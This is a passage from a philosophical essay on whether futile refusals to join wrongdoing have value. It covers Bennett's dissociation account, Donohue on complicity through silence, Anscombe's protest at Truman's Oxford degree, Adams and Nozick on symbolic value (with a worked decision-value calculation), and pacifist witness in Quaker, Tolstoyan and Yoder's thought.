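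Bennett's explanation depends on what he calls expressive actions. In the sense he has in mind, an action or a piece of music is expressive when it captures or embodies what matters about a situation. He hears in the slow movement of a late Beethoven quartet the struggle of someone recovering from an illness who knows that death is close. Christians kneel in church because making themselves low captures their sense of being in the presence of something incomparably higher. With this notion in place, Bennett argues in six steps:

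- A. Some situations call for actions that mark their significance, as well as for actions that change them.
- B. To mark a situation properly, an action has to be expressively adequate, meaning that it has the right expressive properties.
- C. An action is expressively adequate when it manifests the appropriate attitude by referring to the salient features of the situation.
- D. Serious wrongdoing calls for an action of this kind.
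- E. What matters about such wrongdoing is that someone who belongs to the moral community has not met its most basic requirements.
- F. The action that refers to this in the right way is withdrawal or distancing, in other words dissociation.

Bennett concludes that people who do not dissociate themselves from a wrong have failed to mark it as they should, and remain associated with it.

The early steps are plausible. A family that disposed of a grandmother's body as cheaply as the law allowed and went back to work the same afternoon would have missed something, even if none of them was unhappy about it later. Failing to bring anyone back to life doesn't make a funeral futile. If refusing to take part in a wrong is similar, the critic who calls it futile has misunderstood its purpose.

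But we can't tell from the comparison how strong such a reason is. A poor family may rightly spend its savings on medicine for a sick child instead of on a decent burial. Bennett leaves open how strong expressive reasons are. George would need them to be quite strong, since his children lack things they need.

Bennett's notion of expression also differs from the one George's defender needed, on which a refusal reveals a person's values. On Bennett's notion, an act can express an attitude that the person does not have. A hypocrite can kneel without feeling what kneeling expresses, and Martin can keep his distance from a laboratory whose work does not bother him. Bennett can deal with this by adding Hill's requirement that the disapproval be real.

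### Is distance the right response?

The step from marking a wrong to keeping one's distance is much harder to accept. Bennett defends it by eliminating other responses. Doing nothing fails to mark the wrong. Trying to please the wrongdoer is a strange way to mark what one deplores. Imposing moral reform on him fails to treat him as a competent adult who could have done better. Physical punishment, in Bennett's view, has no intelligible symbolic connection with wrongdoing, and permanent exclusion is out of proportion to all but a very few wrongs. Bennett therefore settles on partly and temporarily withdrawing the respect and goodwill that members of a moral community normally show each other.

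This list omits some obvious responses. B could denounce his employer in public, give evidence to the police, or help the victims find a lawyer, and any of these would mark the wrong at least as clearly as distancing himself would. The omission probably comes from step E, which describes wrongdoing entirely in terms of the person who did it. If the most important feature of the situation is what happened to the victims, a fitting response would be directed at them. George's defender should also want the response to be directed at the victims, because he has to show that the refusal concerns somebody other than George.

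Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, considers a different symbolic act and asks why a victim who has no hope of fending off an attacker may still punch or scratch him. The usual principles of self-defence don't permit this, because they allow people to harm an attacker only if doing so is necessary to avert the threat and can avert it. Some philosophers reply that she is successfully defending something else, such as her honour or her dignity. Flanigan thinks she is rejecting the wrong rather than defending anything, and that in some circumstances only a kick or a punch can adequately express that rejection.

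Bennett finds no intelligible connection between a blow and a wrong, but Flanigan thinks a blow can be exactly the fitting response. Although their cases differ, since Flanigan's victim is under attack and B is a third party to wrongs against other people, the contrast suggests that what is fitting depends on a person's relation to the wrong. Keeping his distance makes sense for B, who would otherwise spend his days at the predator's side, but it would mean very little from a stranger on another continent.

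B's case may also mislead us about the source of his taint, because he both fails to keep his distance from his predatory employer and works hard to support the man's day-to-day activities. We can separate these by imagining an employee who does B's job but tells the employer to his face what she thinks of him, and a neighbour who does no work for the man but laughs at his jokes. If the employee seems more implicated than the neighbour, then B's help probably explains more of his complicity than his friendly manner does.

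Bennett also has trouble explaining why failing to mark a wrong makes a person share the blame for it. The introduction to the published version of *Desert and Dissociation* explains this only briefly: a failure to dissociate "leaves one associated with the offence, and hence complicit". Yet he had criticised defenders of desert on this point. He argued that if people have a duty to give wrongdoers what they deserve, someone who neglects it commits a further wrong but does not thereby share responsibility for the first.

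The same objection applies to Bennett. If B fails to mark his employer's wrongs when he ought to, it does not follow that he shares the blame for them. On Lepora and Goodin's account, he would be complicit only if he contributed to the wrongs, and Bennett does not say enough about association to show why that account is mistaken.

### Whose business it is

Nobody can keep a meaningful distance from every wrongdoer, and Bennett accepts that the risk of complicity must have limits. He suggests in a note that these limits depend on standing to blame, meaning roughly whether the wrongdoer's conduct is one's business. When it is, he thinks people sometimes have a duty as well as a right to blame. He does not work out the limits in detail.

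This suggestion helps George's defender with the problem about declining an offer. George did not belong to the laboratory and could reasonably have ignored it. Once the older chemist asked him to join, the laboratory's work arguably became his business, and he had to accept or refuse. So he may have a reason to mark the wrong even though he had no membership to give up.

But standing is a poor guide to how much people have to do. Bennett's real-life example of B's predicament is the racism that Pakistani cricketers met at Yorkshire County Cricket Club. They had to choose between jeopardising their positions by speaking out and accepting what Bennett calls a morally compromised position. One former player, Rana Naved-ul-Hasan, said he had kept quiet because he never wanted to risk his contracts. The taunting was his business, since it targeted players like him, but it would be perverse to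 conclude that he was partly to blame for it. McGary's rule that the powerful must do more is a better guide here, because under it most of the demand would fall on the club's officials and established stars.

Donohue (2024), in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, offers another account of who has to speak up. Alice tells her friend Bernadette that she is cheating on her spouse and lying about it. Benedict, a corporate board member, knows that his corporation's activities are seriously wrong. Neither Bernadette nor Benedict says anything. Donohue thinks both are complicit because they failed in a duty concerning other people's moral deliberation, even if their silence caused nothing and they didn't mean to help anyone do wrong. Bernadette acquired this duty when Alice raised the subject, while Benedict has it because he sits on the board.

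Donohue thinks this duty includes a duty to object, an idea that comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. As with the duty of charity, people have some latitude about when to act on it. It varies with social position, partly because objecting is riskier for some people than for others, so it would require less of the cricketer than of Benedict. It also does not depend on how likely the listener is to accept the objection. If there is such a duty, a protester may have to speak even when she has no hope of persuading anybody, as people who say "one cannot stand silently by" believe.

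Donohue extends the account from silence to action with the case of Betsy, who knowingly drives the getaway car while Adam robs a bank. When Betsy decided whether to drive, she had to consider whether driving was permissible, and that depended on whether the robbery was, because helping Adam is a reason to drive only if what he is doing is permissible. So by driving, she acts as though the robbery is permissible, whatever she privately believes. Donohue thinks this violates a duty to take reasonable care not to give other people false beliefs through one's conduct, or to confirm false beliefs they already have.

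By this reasoning, if George took the job, he would be acting as though research on chemical weapons were permissible, however much he hated it. It is less clear what he would express if he took the job to slow the research down. Donohue considers a case in which Betsy drives only to protect Adam from harm, and thinks that what she expresses depends on the context, not on her intention alone.

Refusing may not be enough to fulfil such a duty. Suppose the laboratory's director asks the bookkeeper what she thinks of its work, and she replies that the commute is too long. She has kept out of the laboratory but stayed silent about the wrong when asked. A refuser who cares about what others believe should give her real reason, at least to the person who made the offer.

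Donohue's account is much weaker where the decision would not affect anyone else's beliefs. If the director already knows that the bookkeeper despises the work, and no one else will ever hear of her decision, she would mislead nobody by taking the job. The defender of the expressive reason wanted it to apply even then. The account also gives a strange explanation of Betsy's complicity, since the bank's customers would complain that she helped to rob them, rather than that she misled anyone about the ethics of robbery.

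### Anscombe and Truman's degree

On 1 May 1956 Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher and research fellow at Somerville College, Oxford, opposed the university's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She objected because, as US president, he had been responsible for the decision to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Tablet's *How Elizabeth Anscombe’s protest changed the course of moral philosophy* quotes that day's *Oxford Mail*, which reported on its front page that she had "caused a sensation". According to The New York Review of Books, very few people opposed the degree, and nobody recorded the number. Truman became a Doctor of Civil Law in June. British Movietone News' *Degree for Mr Truman* (1956) shows the procession and repeats a description of him as the truest of allies and "ever a pattern of simple courage".

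In her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree*, Anscombe denied that her opposition had been a gesture of protest against atomic bombs, although it looks like a model symbolic protest. She called protests by people without power a waste of time. She objected to Oxford's own proposal to honour a man who had ordered a massacre, arguing that people can share in the guilt of a bad action by praising it.

This is right only if people can share in the guilt of something that is already over. Nothing done in Oxford in 1956 could have contributed to the bombings of 1945, so Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity would not cover this case. Bennett's account is wide enough, since he thinks explicitly approving of an offence after someone has committed it may be one source of complicity. But Bennett has to show that people must do something to mark a wrong, whereas Anscombe only had to show that they must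 not celebrate the person responsible for it.

Distance is also plainly a fitting response in her case. An honorary degree is a mark of respect, so withholding it is the obvious way to show that the respect is misplaced. The degree was almost certainly her business too, because she was a member of the university and it was acting in its members' name.

Her opposition was also not merely symbolic by Hill's standard, because she used the university's own procedure for refusing a degree, and it could work. In 1975 the same procedure stopped an honorary degree for Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan, by 239 votes to 181. Once she had lost, people who agreed with her could no longer prevent the honour, but she suggested that they could still stay away from the ceremony. Staying away was the kind of refusal George's defender has in mind, since it would change nothing but would keep them from joining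 in the applause.

George's position is different, because he could work for the laboratory without praising it. He could even tell everyone he met that the research was an outrage. He would still be helping to make the weapons, which is more serious than clapping at a ceremony, but the objection to that concerns what he contributes rather than what he expresses. The bookkeeper contributes very little, and she praises nobody by adding up the laboratory's bills. If she took the job, Anscombe's argument would give her a good reason to miss the dinner in honour of the director, but it doesn't give her a reason to turn the job down.

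## Adams and Nozick on the worth of standing for something

Anscombe refused to honour a man whose orders she thought murderous, and Oxford gave her a procedure for opposing the honour, but many people who refuse to honour what they think evil have no such procedure. In *Symbolic Value*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1997) asks what is admirable about them when they sacrifice a great deal by refusing and probably help nobody. He answers that an action can be good or bad because of what it stands for as well as what it causes. If he is right, George's refusal could have worth even though he had no tie to the laboratory to break.

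### Martyrdom and the Hitler salute

Adams begins with martyrs, a word that comes from the Greek for "witness". He uses it for people who testify to something they believe and suffer a substantial loss because others oppose their cause, whether or not they die for it. A man who ruins himself to build a monument to a hero everybody admires is not a martyr, since he has no opponents. The early Christian Church forbade its members to offer a pagan sacrifice, whatever the threat, even when refusing would do no good. It is not obvious what harm a Christian would have done by burning a pinch of incense to the emperor while privately keeping his faith.

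Adams is a theist, but he thinks that answering "God commanded it" only postpones the question, because we would still want to know why God would ask people to suffer for nothing. The puzzle also arises without religion. His example concerns Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who led resistance to Hitler within the Protestant church.

On 17 June 1940 Bonhoeffer was sitting outside a café at a German seaside resort with Eberhard Bethge, his friend and later his biographer, when news came over the loudspeaker that France had surrendered. People jumped up, some onto chairs, and sang patriotic and Nazi songs with their arms outstretched. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute. Bethge stood dazed until Bonhoeffer whispered, "Raise your arm! Are you crazy?" Bonhoeffer told him later that they would now have to run risks for very different things, but not for that salute.

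Bonhoeffer protested publicly against the Nazis during the 1930s, then turned to conspiracy. He worked inside German military intelligence, and the Nazis executed him for his part in a plot to kill Hitler. Adams considers his death heroic but not a martyrdom, because a conspirator acts in secret and so testifies to nothing. *Dietrich Bonhoeffer in Martyrological Perspective* (1999), a dissertation, argues that he can still plausibly be fitted into the church's martyr tradition.

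Adams would like the story of Bonhoeffer's life better without the salute in the café, but he does not say that Bonhoeffer ought to have refused to give it. He expects most people to agree that refusing would also have been admirable. They can think so without believing that a silent protest would have achieved anything.

Adams thinks it is backwards to explain the value of refusing by saying that it would have protected Bonhoeffer's moral character. The salute would have harmed his character only if it betrayed his ideals, and the puzzle is why a mere gesture should count as a betrayal. The same reasoning applies to the charge that a refuser only wants to keep her hands clean. Unless she is confused, that can't be her only concern, because she must think something about the act would dirty them.

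Truthfulness does not explain it either. Bonhoeffer told many lies as a conspirator, and most of them are easier to accept than the salute. And we would have limited admiration for someone who let the Nazis catch him because he thought carrying forged papers was dishonest. Adams concludes that it matters what people testify for or against. Refusing the salute is a way of being against Nazism, and a major part of virtue is "to be for the good and against the bad".

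Most of Adams's argument depends on this claim. He says in a note that the claim does not require belief in God, but does require that being for the good is morally good whether or not it has any effect. Some consequentialists would disagree, because they think virtues are good only insofar as virtuous people tend to do useful things. Adams (2010) later used the idea to define virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good", in attitude as well as in action. Because this definition includes attitude, it allows for a chemist who takes the weapons job to feed his family but still hates the weapons. The question is what he lacks if he never shows that he is against them.

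### Why opposing an evil takes symbols

Adams replies that without symbols people could not be for or against most goods and evils. A dog can be gentle and love its mistress, but it cannot favour gentleness in general. At most it likes gentle treatment and dislikes rough treatment. People can favour gentleness or oppose cruelty because they can declare their allegiance, to others or to themselves, through words and other conventional symbols.

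The argument is convincing as a claim about thought. George could recoil from a photograph of a gassed soldier without any symbols, but to oppose chemical warfare in general, including attacks that nobody has yet made, he needs some way to represent it. However, this doesn't show that he has to decline the job. Adams allows that people can declare their allegiance privately, so George could tell himself that he opposes chemical warfare and still take the job.

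Adams also argues that it is hard to stay opposed to something without expressing that opposition. Someone who hides every sign of her opposition to a regime may begin to wonder whether she is really against it or only wishes she were. This is close to Anderson and Pildes's view that expressing an attitude makes it real, but Adams's claim is partly a psychological prediction, and he relies on readers to find it plausible. Bonhoeffer is a difficult case for the claim because he hid his opposition from the authorities and still died for it. However, he could be frank with Bethge and the other conspirators, and Adams mentions friends as a sufficient audience. By that standard, the bookkeeper could keep the laboratory's accounts and tell her friends what she thinks of nerve gas, though her work might make them doubt how strongly she opposed it.

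Applying the theory to jobs raises a further difficulty. Adams distinguishes conventional symbols from natural signs. When students worked by oil lamps, a lamp burning at midnight was a natural sign of hard work, because studying late uses up oil. People who leave a light on to deter burglars while they are out may mislead them, but they are not lying, because leaving a light on is not testimony, which depends on mutually understood conventions. Everybody in the café knew what a raised arm meant, and therefore what keeping one's arm down would mean.

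George's refusal is more like the lamp. It may be a sign of his convictions, since they caused it, but turning down a job is not by convention a declaration against the employer. People also don't profess loyalty to an employer's aims by taking a job, as they did to Hitler by saluting him. Adams does not limit expression to conventional symbols, and he accepts that people can express their loyalties by keeping their hands clean. But the salute and the pinch of incense were professions of loyalty, which is a large part of why refusing them seems admirable. George would have to say why he was declining the job to make his refusal a comparable profession.

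### Acting well when nothing will help

Adams thinks symbolic acts matter most to people who can do little else. He argues that utilitarian reasoning is useful only when people can estimate fairly reliably what their options would lead to and have some option with a significant chance of making things substantially better. He suspects that neither was true of Bonhoeffer. The Stoics and most religions have advice for people in that position, but most modern moral theories have none, because they treat ethics as a guide to action rather than to living well. According to Adams, oppressed peoples, persecuted minorities and the inmates of concentration camps can still live well in one important respect, by showing what they are for and against.

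Adams also notes that when friends are ill, most of us can't do much about their health, so we send cards and flowers. A consequentialist might say we send them to cheer the patient up. Adams answers that they cheer the patient up because he is glad his friends are for him, so the good effect depends on what the cards and flowers stand for.

This does not yet show that the flowers would be worth sending if they had no effect. Suppose the patient is unconscious and will never wake. Many people would still bring flowers, and few of us would tell them they were wasting their money. This supports Adams to some extent, though the flowers may also comfort the person who brings them.

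The consequentialist philosopher Richard Boyd was more hopeful about reducing helplessness because he traced much of it to bad social, economic and political structures. Adams (2003) replied in *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* that even in a social paradise, people would still die and some would still lose political conflicts. He thought his good education and money to give probably gave him more political influence than he would have in a fairer world. He was one of about six billion people with conflicting views, who could not all get their way.

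Boyd's consequentialism is indirect, meaning that it judges an act by something other than the act's own results, such as whether it conforms to a practice that has good results. Like Blackburn's point about rules, this could support a refusal that changes nothing by itself, since a custom of refusing weapons work might make it harder for laboratories to recruit. Adams found this thought less inspiring than the thought of standing for the good, and suspected that anyone it did inspire was really thinking of standing for the good. But a reason can be sound without being inspiring, and this one has the advantage that the custom might help the victims.

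It is not clear how helpless George is. He might be able to slow the research, but he can't predict very reliably what would happen if he accepted the job. Jim knows what each choice will lead to, and nineteen lives depend on it. Adams's conditions therefore explain why consequences should count for more in Jim's decision than in George's.

### When the symbol costs too much

Adams also gives a more direct reason for Jim to accept. He holds that a symbolic act can lose its expressive value if its expected consequences would do too much harm to the concern it is supposed to express. If posing as a Nazi had given Bonhoeffer a unique opportunity to ensure that a plot against the regime succeeded, refusing the salute would have been irresponsible. If there had been no realistic hope of resisting, refusing it might have been his best way of being against Nazism. Adams thinks the real situation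 was probably in between, but closer to hopeless than Bonhoeffer could believe.

Jim would presumably refuse out of respect for the captives' lives, but his refusal would express that respect very badly, because nineteen of them would die as a result. George's refusal might too, if his rival made the gas deadlier.

The hardship of George's children is a different kind of harm, since his refusal is not meant to express concern for them. It falls under Adams's broader principle that when people have a realistic chance to achieve a significant good or prevent a significant harm, love for the good will usually give them more reason to do that than to make a purely symbolic gesture. George's children are surely part of the good he should be for.

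Symbolic protest is rarely the only way to oppose an evil, so even someone who is helpless need not choose it. Adams points out that people can also conspire against a regime, even when they know the conspiracy is hopeless. He is sceptical of any general rule for choosing between the two and thinks the choice depends on a person's vocation, which Adams (2002) explains in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods* as the particular goods that God gives someone to love. A secular reader might say that some people are suited to public protest and others to patient work behind the scenes. The choice also depends on how much people hope to achieve, as Adams shows from a dispute about pacifism between the theologians Reinhold Niebuhr and James McClendon.

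Like Hill, Adams warns against letting symbols replace practical goodness. He cites the biblical prophets, who condemned people who worshipped God but did nothing to imitate his justice.

In his reply to Boyd, Adams explained that he wanted to justify admiring people who choose the symbolic act, not to fault those who refrain. His theory could therefore support admiring George if he refuses without blaming him if he accepts. This answers people who see no value in a futile refusal, but it gives George little help in deciding whether that value is worth his family's income.

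### Symbolic utility

The American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to fit symbolic value into decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He first set out the idea in a pair of Princeton lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), and developed it in his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993).

Nozick started from Freud's explanation of neurotic behaviour, in which a man may wash his hands over and over because washing symbolises getting rid of guilt. Nozick noticed that the symbolism alone cannot explain the washing. The man must also want to be free of guilt, and some of the value he places on that must pass back to the act that symbolises it. Nozick called this value the act's symbolic utility. In ordinary decision theory, value passes back from outcomes to the actions that cause them. A bitter medicine, for example, is worth taking because it makes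 people well. Nozick added that value can also pass back to an act from what it symbolises.

Nozick considered a variant in which the possibility of expressing an attitude passes back to an act from what it symbolizes, and the person values expressing that attitude. This would explain why most people who feel guilty don't wash their hands all day, since someone who has just expressed an attitude may have less need to express it again. But he thought the utility theory could explain this too, because guilt may matter less to someone who has just done something about it, or hunger may matter more. He did not insist on either version.

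Nozick didn't think symbolic utility was always neurotic. In his view, treating people with respect puts us "on the side of" what we value, and this is part of our reason for acting ethically. He imagined a critic who says that only what actually occurs should count because it is the bottom line, and he asked why the bottom line is better than all the other lines. George's critic can easily answer that nerve gas kills people, but this shows only that consequences matter a great deal, which Nozick accepted.

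Nozick also gave many examples of symbolic utility leading people astray. Men have died in duels to maintain their honour, and people put up with dire consequences to avoid losing face. People who persist in an act despite strong evidence that it doesn't work, or who refuse to look at the evidence, may be doing it for what it symbolises. He suggested that some measures against drugs may symbolise reducing drug use, and that minimum wage laws may symbolise helping the poor, whatever their effects.

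This is a useful test for refusers. If George would not listen to anything about his rival, in case it gave him a reason to take the job, we could suspect that he cared more about the symbol than about the weapons. When a symbolic act would have terrible consequences, Nozick recommended finding another that symbolises nearly as much and does less damage. A bookkeeper who badly needed the wages might take the job and give a tenth of her pay to a campaign against chemical weapons, if she thought that would express her opposition nearly as well.

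Nozick wanted a general criterion for telling good symbolic meanings from bad ones but didn't have one. He suggested asking whether we would still want to act on a meaning once we knew its origin, and tracking what our acts symbolise separately from what they cause.

Nozick's theory has no criterion for which symbolic meanings are admissible, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to defend George. In the theory, an act's symbolic utility depends on how much the person values what it symbolises. A committed Nazi in the café would have gained a lot of symbolic utility by saluting. Martin, who declined the laboratory's offer so that nobody could blame him, might gain as much by refusing as Ruth, who declined for the victims' sake. Nozick accepted that symbolic meanings, like desires, can be bad, and said that a further theory was needed to determine which ones are admissible.

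Adams avoids this problem because he counts a symbolic act as good only if it is a way of being for something good or against something bad. He also noted that Freudian symbols have no place in his theory, and he doubted that Nozick's, which concerns outcomes and actions, could easily include symbolising God or an ethical principle. Both philosophers agreed that an act can have symbolic worth without causing any good.

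### Symbols and probability

Decision theorists usually multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of winning £1,000 is worth about £100 to someone who doesn't mind risk. Nozick argued that symbolic utility doesn't follow this rule. An act with a one-in-ten chance of achieving a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, because it may not symbolise the goal at all. Taking a risk can also have its own symbolic meaning, such as daring or foolhardiness.

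Nozick thought the special symbolic value of certainty might explain why raising a probability from 0.9 to 1 seems to matter more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Similarly, people care more about reducing the instances of an evil from one to none than from two to one. Nozick had earlier called this the mark of an ideologue, but later thought it was better described as a mark of symbolic meaning.

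Refusals are often all-or-nothing in this way. Suppose one chemist cuts his weapons projects from two to one, and another gives up her only project. If the projects are equally harmful and nobody takes them over, the two chemists do equal good. Yet only the second can say that she has nothing to do with chemical warfare, and many people would admire her more. Nozick's account explains that reaction, but it also gives a reason to distrust the reaction, since potential victims gain just as much from the chemist who keeps one project.

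### The rule for combining them

Nozick's rule grew out of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Someone offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the second. A being who is extremely good at predicting people's choices has already put the million in the second box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if he didn't. Taking only the second box is excellent evidence that the million is there. But your choice can't change what the boxes contain, and whatever they contain, you will get $1,000 more by taking both.

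Philosophers disagree about which argument is right. Nozick observed that few people follow either of them wherever it leads. Those who would take both boxes hesitate if the first contains only $1, and those who would take one hesitate if the first contains $900,000. He concluded that both kinds of reasoning have some legitimate force, and that a rational person should give weight to each. He then added symbolic utility as a third consideration:

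DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

- DV(A) is the decision-value of an action A. A rational person chooses the action with the highest decision-value.
- CEU(A) is its causally expected utility. To calculate it, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by a probability that reflects only how far A would bring that outcome about, and add up the results.
- EEU(A) is its evidentially expected utility. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the probability of each outcome given that the person does A, even if A is merely a sign of that outcome.
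- SU(A) is its symbolic utility, the value that passes to A from what it symbolises.
- Wc, We and Ws are the weights that the person gives to the three kinds of utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the same distinction between CEU and EEU. In causal decision theory, the probabilities depend on the act causally rather than merely evidentially. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to choose a certain career and to develop a disease. Choosing the career is then evidence that a person will develop the disease, which lowers its EEU, but it does not cause the disease, so its CEU stays the same. Similarly, George's refusal might be evidence that other chemists with similar scruples are refusing too, even though he has no influence on them.

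The evidential calculation normally includes causal effects, since causing something is one way of making it likely. To avoid counting them twice, Nozick suggested that EEU should cover only evidential connections that do not derive from causal ones.

Nozick kept symbolic utility separate from the utilities of outcomes partly because it behaves differently with probabilities, and partly because what an act symbolises depends on the alternatives. For example, cooperating when one could gain by letting the other person down can symbolise being a cooperative person, but it symbolises this less and less if the other person keeps refusing to cooperate.

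### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chemist assigns these values to accepting and refusing a post in a weapons laboratory:

| Option | CEU | SU |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | −20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 20 |

Accepting has the better consequences, perhaps because of the salary, but it symbolises something she hates. To keep the calculation simple, let her ignore evidential utility, so that We = 0, and let the other two weights add up to 1, so that Wc = 1 − Ws. Then:

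DV(accept) = 10(1 − Ws) − 20Ws = 10 − 30Ws

DV(refuse) = 0(1 − Ws) + 20Ws = 20Ws

Refusing is the better choice when 20Ws is greater than 10 − 30Ws, that is, when Ws is greater than 0.2. She should refuse even if she cares much more about consequences than about symbols.

Now suppose accepting would do far more good, perhaps because she could keep out a dangerous rival, so its CEU rises to 100. DV(accept) becomes 100 − 120Ws, and refusing has the higher DV only if Ws is greater than 100/140, or about 0.71. If she weights symbols and consequences equally (Ws = 0.5), she should refuse the first offer and accept the second.

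With that weight, she should switch from refusing to accepting once the CEU of accepting exceeds 40. Every weight below 1 has such a switching point, so the rule can give some value to futile refusals without requiring anyone to refuse regardless of the consequences. Under this rule, Jim could have a real symbolic reason not to shoot the captive and still have to shoot him, because saving nineteen lives would outweigh that reason unless Ws was extremely close to 1 or the symbolic stakes were enormous.

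### Weights and scales

The rule does not specify the weights, and Nozick said he would welcome a theory to specify or restrict them. He compared the gap to one in Bayesian reasoning, which provides a method for revising beliefs in light of evidence but not the probabilities to start from. He also allowed the weights to differ between kinds of decision.

If George sets Ws at 0.8 and his critic sets it at 0.1, they can agree on every number in the table, do the arithmetic correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, whether the CEU of accepting is 10 or 100. The formula shows them what they disagree about but gives neither a reason to change his weight. It does put some pressure on people to be consistent. A chemist who refuses a weapons job even though this greatly harms his family, but would not give up a holiday to avoid a similar symbolic wrong, would have to explain why the two decisions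 deserve different weights.

The calculation also assumes that the two columns of the table use the same unit. If the chemist doubled both symbolic values to −40 and 40, the first threshold would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11. Moving the zero point has no such effect, so if she instead added 20 to both original values, making them 0 and 40, the threshold would still be 0.2. Someone who wanted to justify a refusal could therefore stretch the symbolic scale as easily as give symbolic value more weight.

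Nozick answered that symbolic utility is the familiar kind of utility, connected to an act through what the act symbolizes, rather than a special kind, so both columns should use the same scale. Decision theorists commonly measure utility by asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between a better one and a worse one. Nozick specified that the options in these choices must have no relevant symbolic or evidential connections of their own, because those would distort the result.

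It is hard to see how anyone could meet that requirement for the things a refusal symbolises. To measure how much George values being an opponent of chemical warfare, we would have to offer him gambles in which he might lose that commitment and gain something else, such as money. He might well refuse to gamble with it at all, and his refusal would be symbolic too. Adams doubted that symbolic value naturally belongs in a calculation. He wrote that in some of the most interesting symbolic acts a person "throws such calculations to the winds", and may be quite right to do so.

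## Pacifist witness and refusal without hope of success

Christian pacifists have long defended refusals they did not expect to change anything. They call this witness, meaning living publicly by a truth whether or not doing so works as a strategy. Witness is broader than martyrdom, since it need not involve much sacrifice. The idea of witness could give George's defender a reason to think that success is the wrong measure of a refusal. But pacifists usually explain it through beliefs about God and the church, and many people who refuse to do wrong do not share those beliefs.

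### The Quaker testimony

In January 1661 (still 1660 in the English calendar), the Quakers presented a declaration to King Charles II. They rejected all wars and fighting "for any end or under any pretence whatsoever", and called this their testimony to the whole world. They also wanted to convince the king that they were not plotting against him, because another sect had just staged an armed rising in London and the authorities had responded by arresting thousands of Quakers.

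The Quakers claimed that the Spirit of Christ guided them and would never move them to fight, even for the kingdom of Christ. In a passage that appears in The Friend's *The Peace Testimony of the Religious Society of Friends*, they said that this Spirit does not change, which answers a sceptic who asks whether it might someday tell them to take up swords. Their refusal was therefore testimony about what Christ is like, and fighting as soon as a cause seemed good enough would have been false testimony about him.

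An article in Friends Journal, a Quaker magazine, argues that the declaration is not an antiwar statement. Many Quakers had served in the English civil wars. Early Quakers also thought they were the only true Christians, "the Elect People of God", and that such people could not use violence. If they were explaining their own conduct rather than trying to stop the king from fighting, it would be odd to call their refusal futile. But this reading makes it harder to answer the charge that they cared mainly about keeping their own hands clean, because people who describe themselves as harmless, innocent and elect seem to be talking mainly about themselves.

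### Tolstoy's conscript

Two centuries later, American Quakers wrote to the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy to say they agreed with his views on non-resistance. He described their letters at the start of *The Kingdom of God Is Within You* (1894). Tolstoy and the Quakers both thought that Jesus had forbidden his followers to resist evil by force, and that Christians therefore had to refuse military service. Unlike the Quakers, Tolstoy expected such refusals to bring down governments.

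Tolstoy described what happens when a conscript politely refuses to take the army's oath because the gospel forbids it. The officers send for a priest, who cannot persuade him. The political police find no sign that he is a revolutionary, and doctors find no sign of madness. Tolstoy thought governments feared such people more than anarchists with bombs, because the police knew how to deal with bombers, but a state that called itself Christian had trouble explaining why it was punishing a man for obeying Christ. Armies depend on public opinion, which he believed could change quickly once people openly admitted what they already knew.

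Tolstoy's conscript therefore has some hope of success when he refuses. According to *The Dichotomy Between Faithfulness and Effectiveness* (Harder, 2007), the theologian John Howard Yoder credited Tolstoy with finding a way out of the choice between being faithful but ineffective and being effective but compromised. But this solution depends on Tolstoy's forecast, which was poor. Russia mobilised millions of men in 1914, twenty years after the book appeared.

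Tolstoy also held that people can always recognise the truth and profess it, even when they control nothing else. This claim does not depend on any forecast, and it resembles Adams's view that helpless people can still stand for something. But a conscript could profess the truth about war and still serve. To explain why he should refuse, Tolstoy needed his belief that Jesus had forbidden people to serve.

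### Yoder on obedience and effectiveness

Yoder, an American who died in 1997, gave the most influential modern account of pacifist witness. He belonged to the Mennonites, a Protestant church that has traditionally refused military service. He sexually abused many women, and pacifist theologians have had to ask whether this discredits his theology.

Yoder (1954) argued in *Peace Without Eschatology?* that pacifism makes sense only in light of eschatology, the Christian doctrine of how history will end. He thought two ages now overlap. The old age is human history apart from Christ, and its social form is the world, where the state keeps order by force. The new age is the kingdom of God, and its social form is the church. Borrowing a comparison from the theologian Oscar Cullmann, Yoder likened the present to the months after the Allies landed in France on D-Day, when the outcome of the war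 was settled but the fighting went on. He believed Christ has already won the decisive victory over evil, though evil persists.

On this view, Jesus showed how God deals with evil when he turned down political power and let his enemies kill him. He gave up effectiveness for the sake of love, and God made his death a victory by raising him from the dead. Christians should follow his example and leave the victory to God. Yoder concluded that nonresistance is right "not because it works" but because it anticipates Christ's final triumph.

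In *The Politics of Jesus* (1972), his best-known book, Yoder challenged three assumptions that he thought people make when they try to steer history. According to Harder, these are that they understand cause and effect well enough to move society in the direction they choose, that they know which goal it should move towards, and that effectiveness in reaching that goal is a moral standard. Yoder objected mainly to the third. He asked whether it is our business to guide our actions by the course we want history to take, even if we could measure effectiveness. *Pacifism as a Way of Knowing* (Mast, 2015) quotes his alternative view, that the connection between obedience and God's triumph is "not a relationship of cause and effect but one of cross and resurrection".

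Yoder still expected obedience to succeed, but he thought that God would bring the success about and that nobody could work out how. When he revised the book in 1994, he added that following Jesus "does not mean renouncing effectiveness", because Jesus shows which ways of acting go with "the grain of the cosmos". Harder thinks Yoder had either developed his view over the years or found a clearer way to express it. Either way, Yoder held that refusals, at least by faithful Christians, always achieve something in the end, so he did not defend refusals that achieve nothing.

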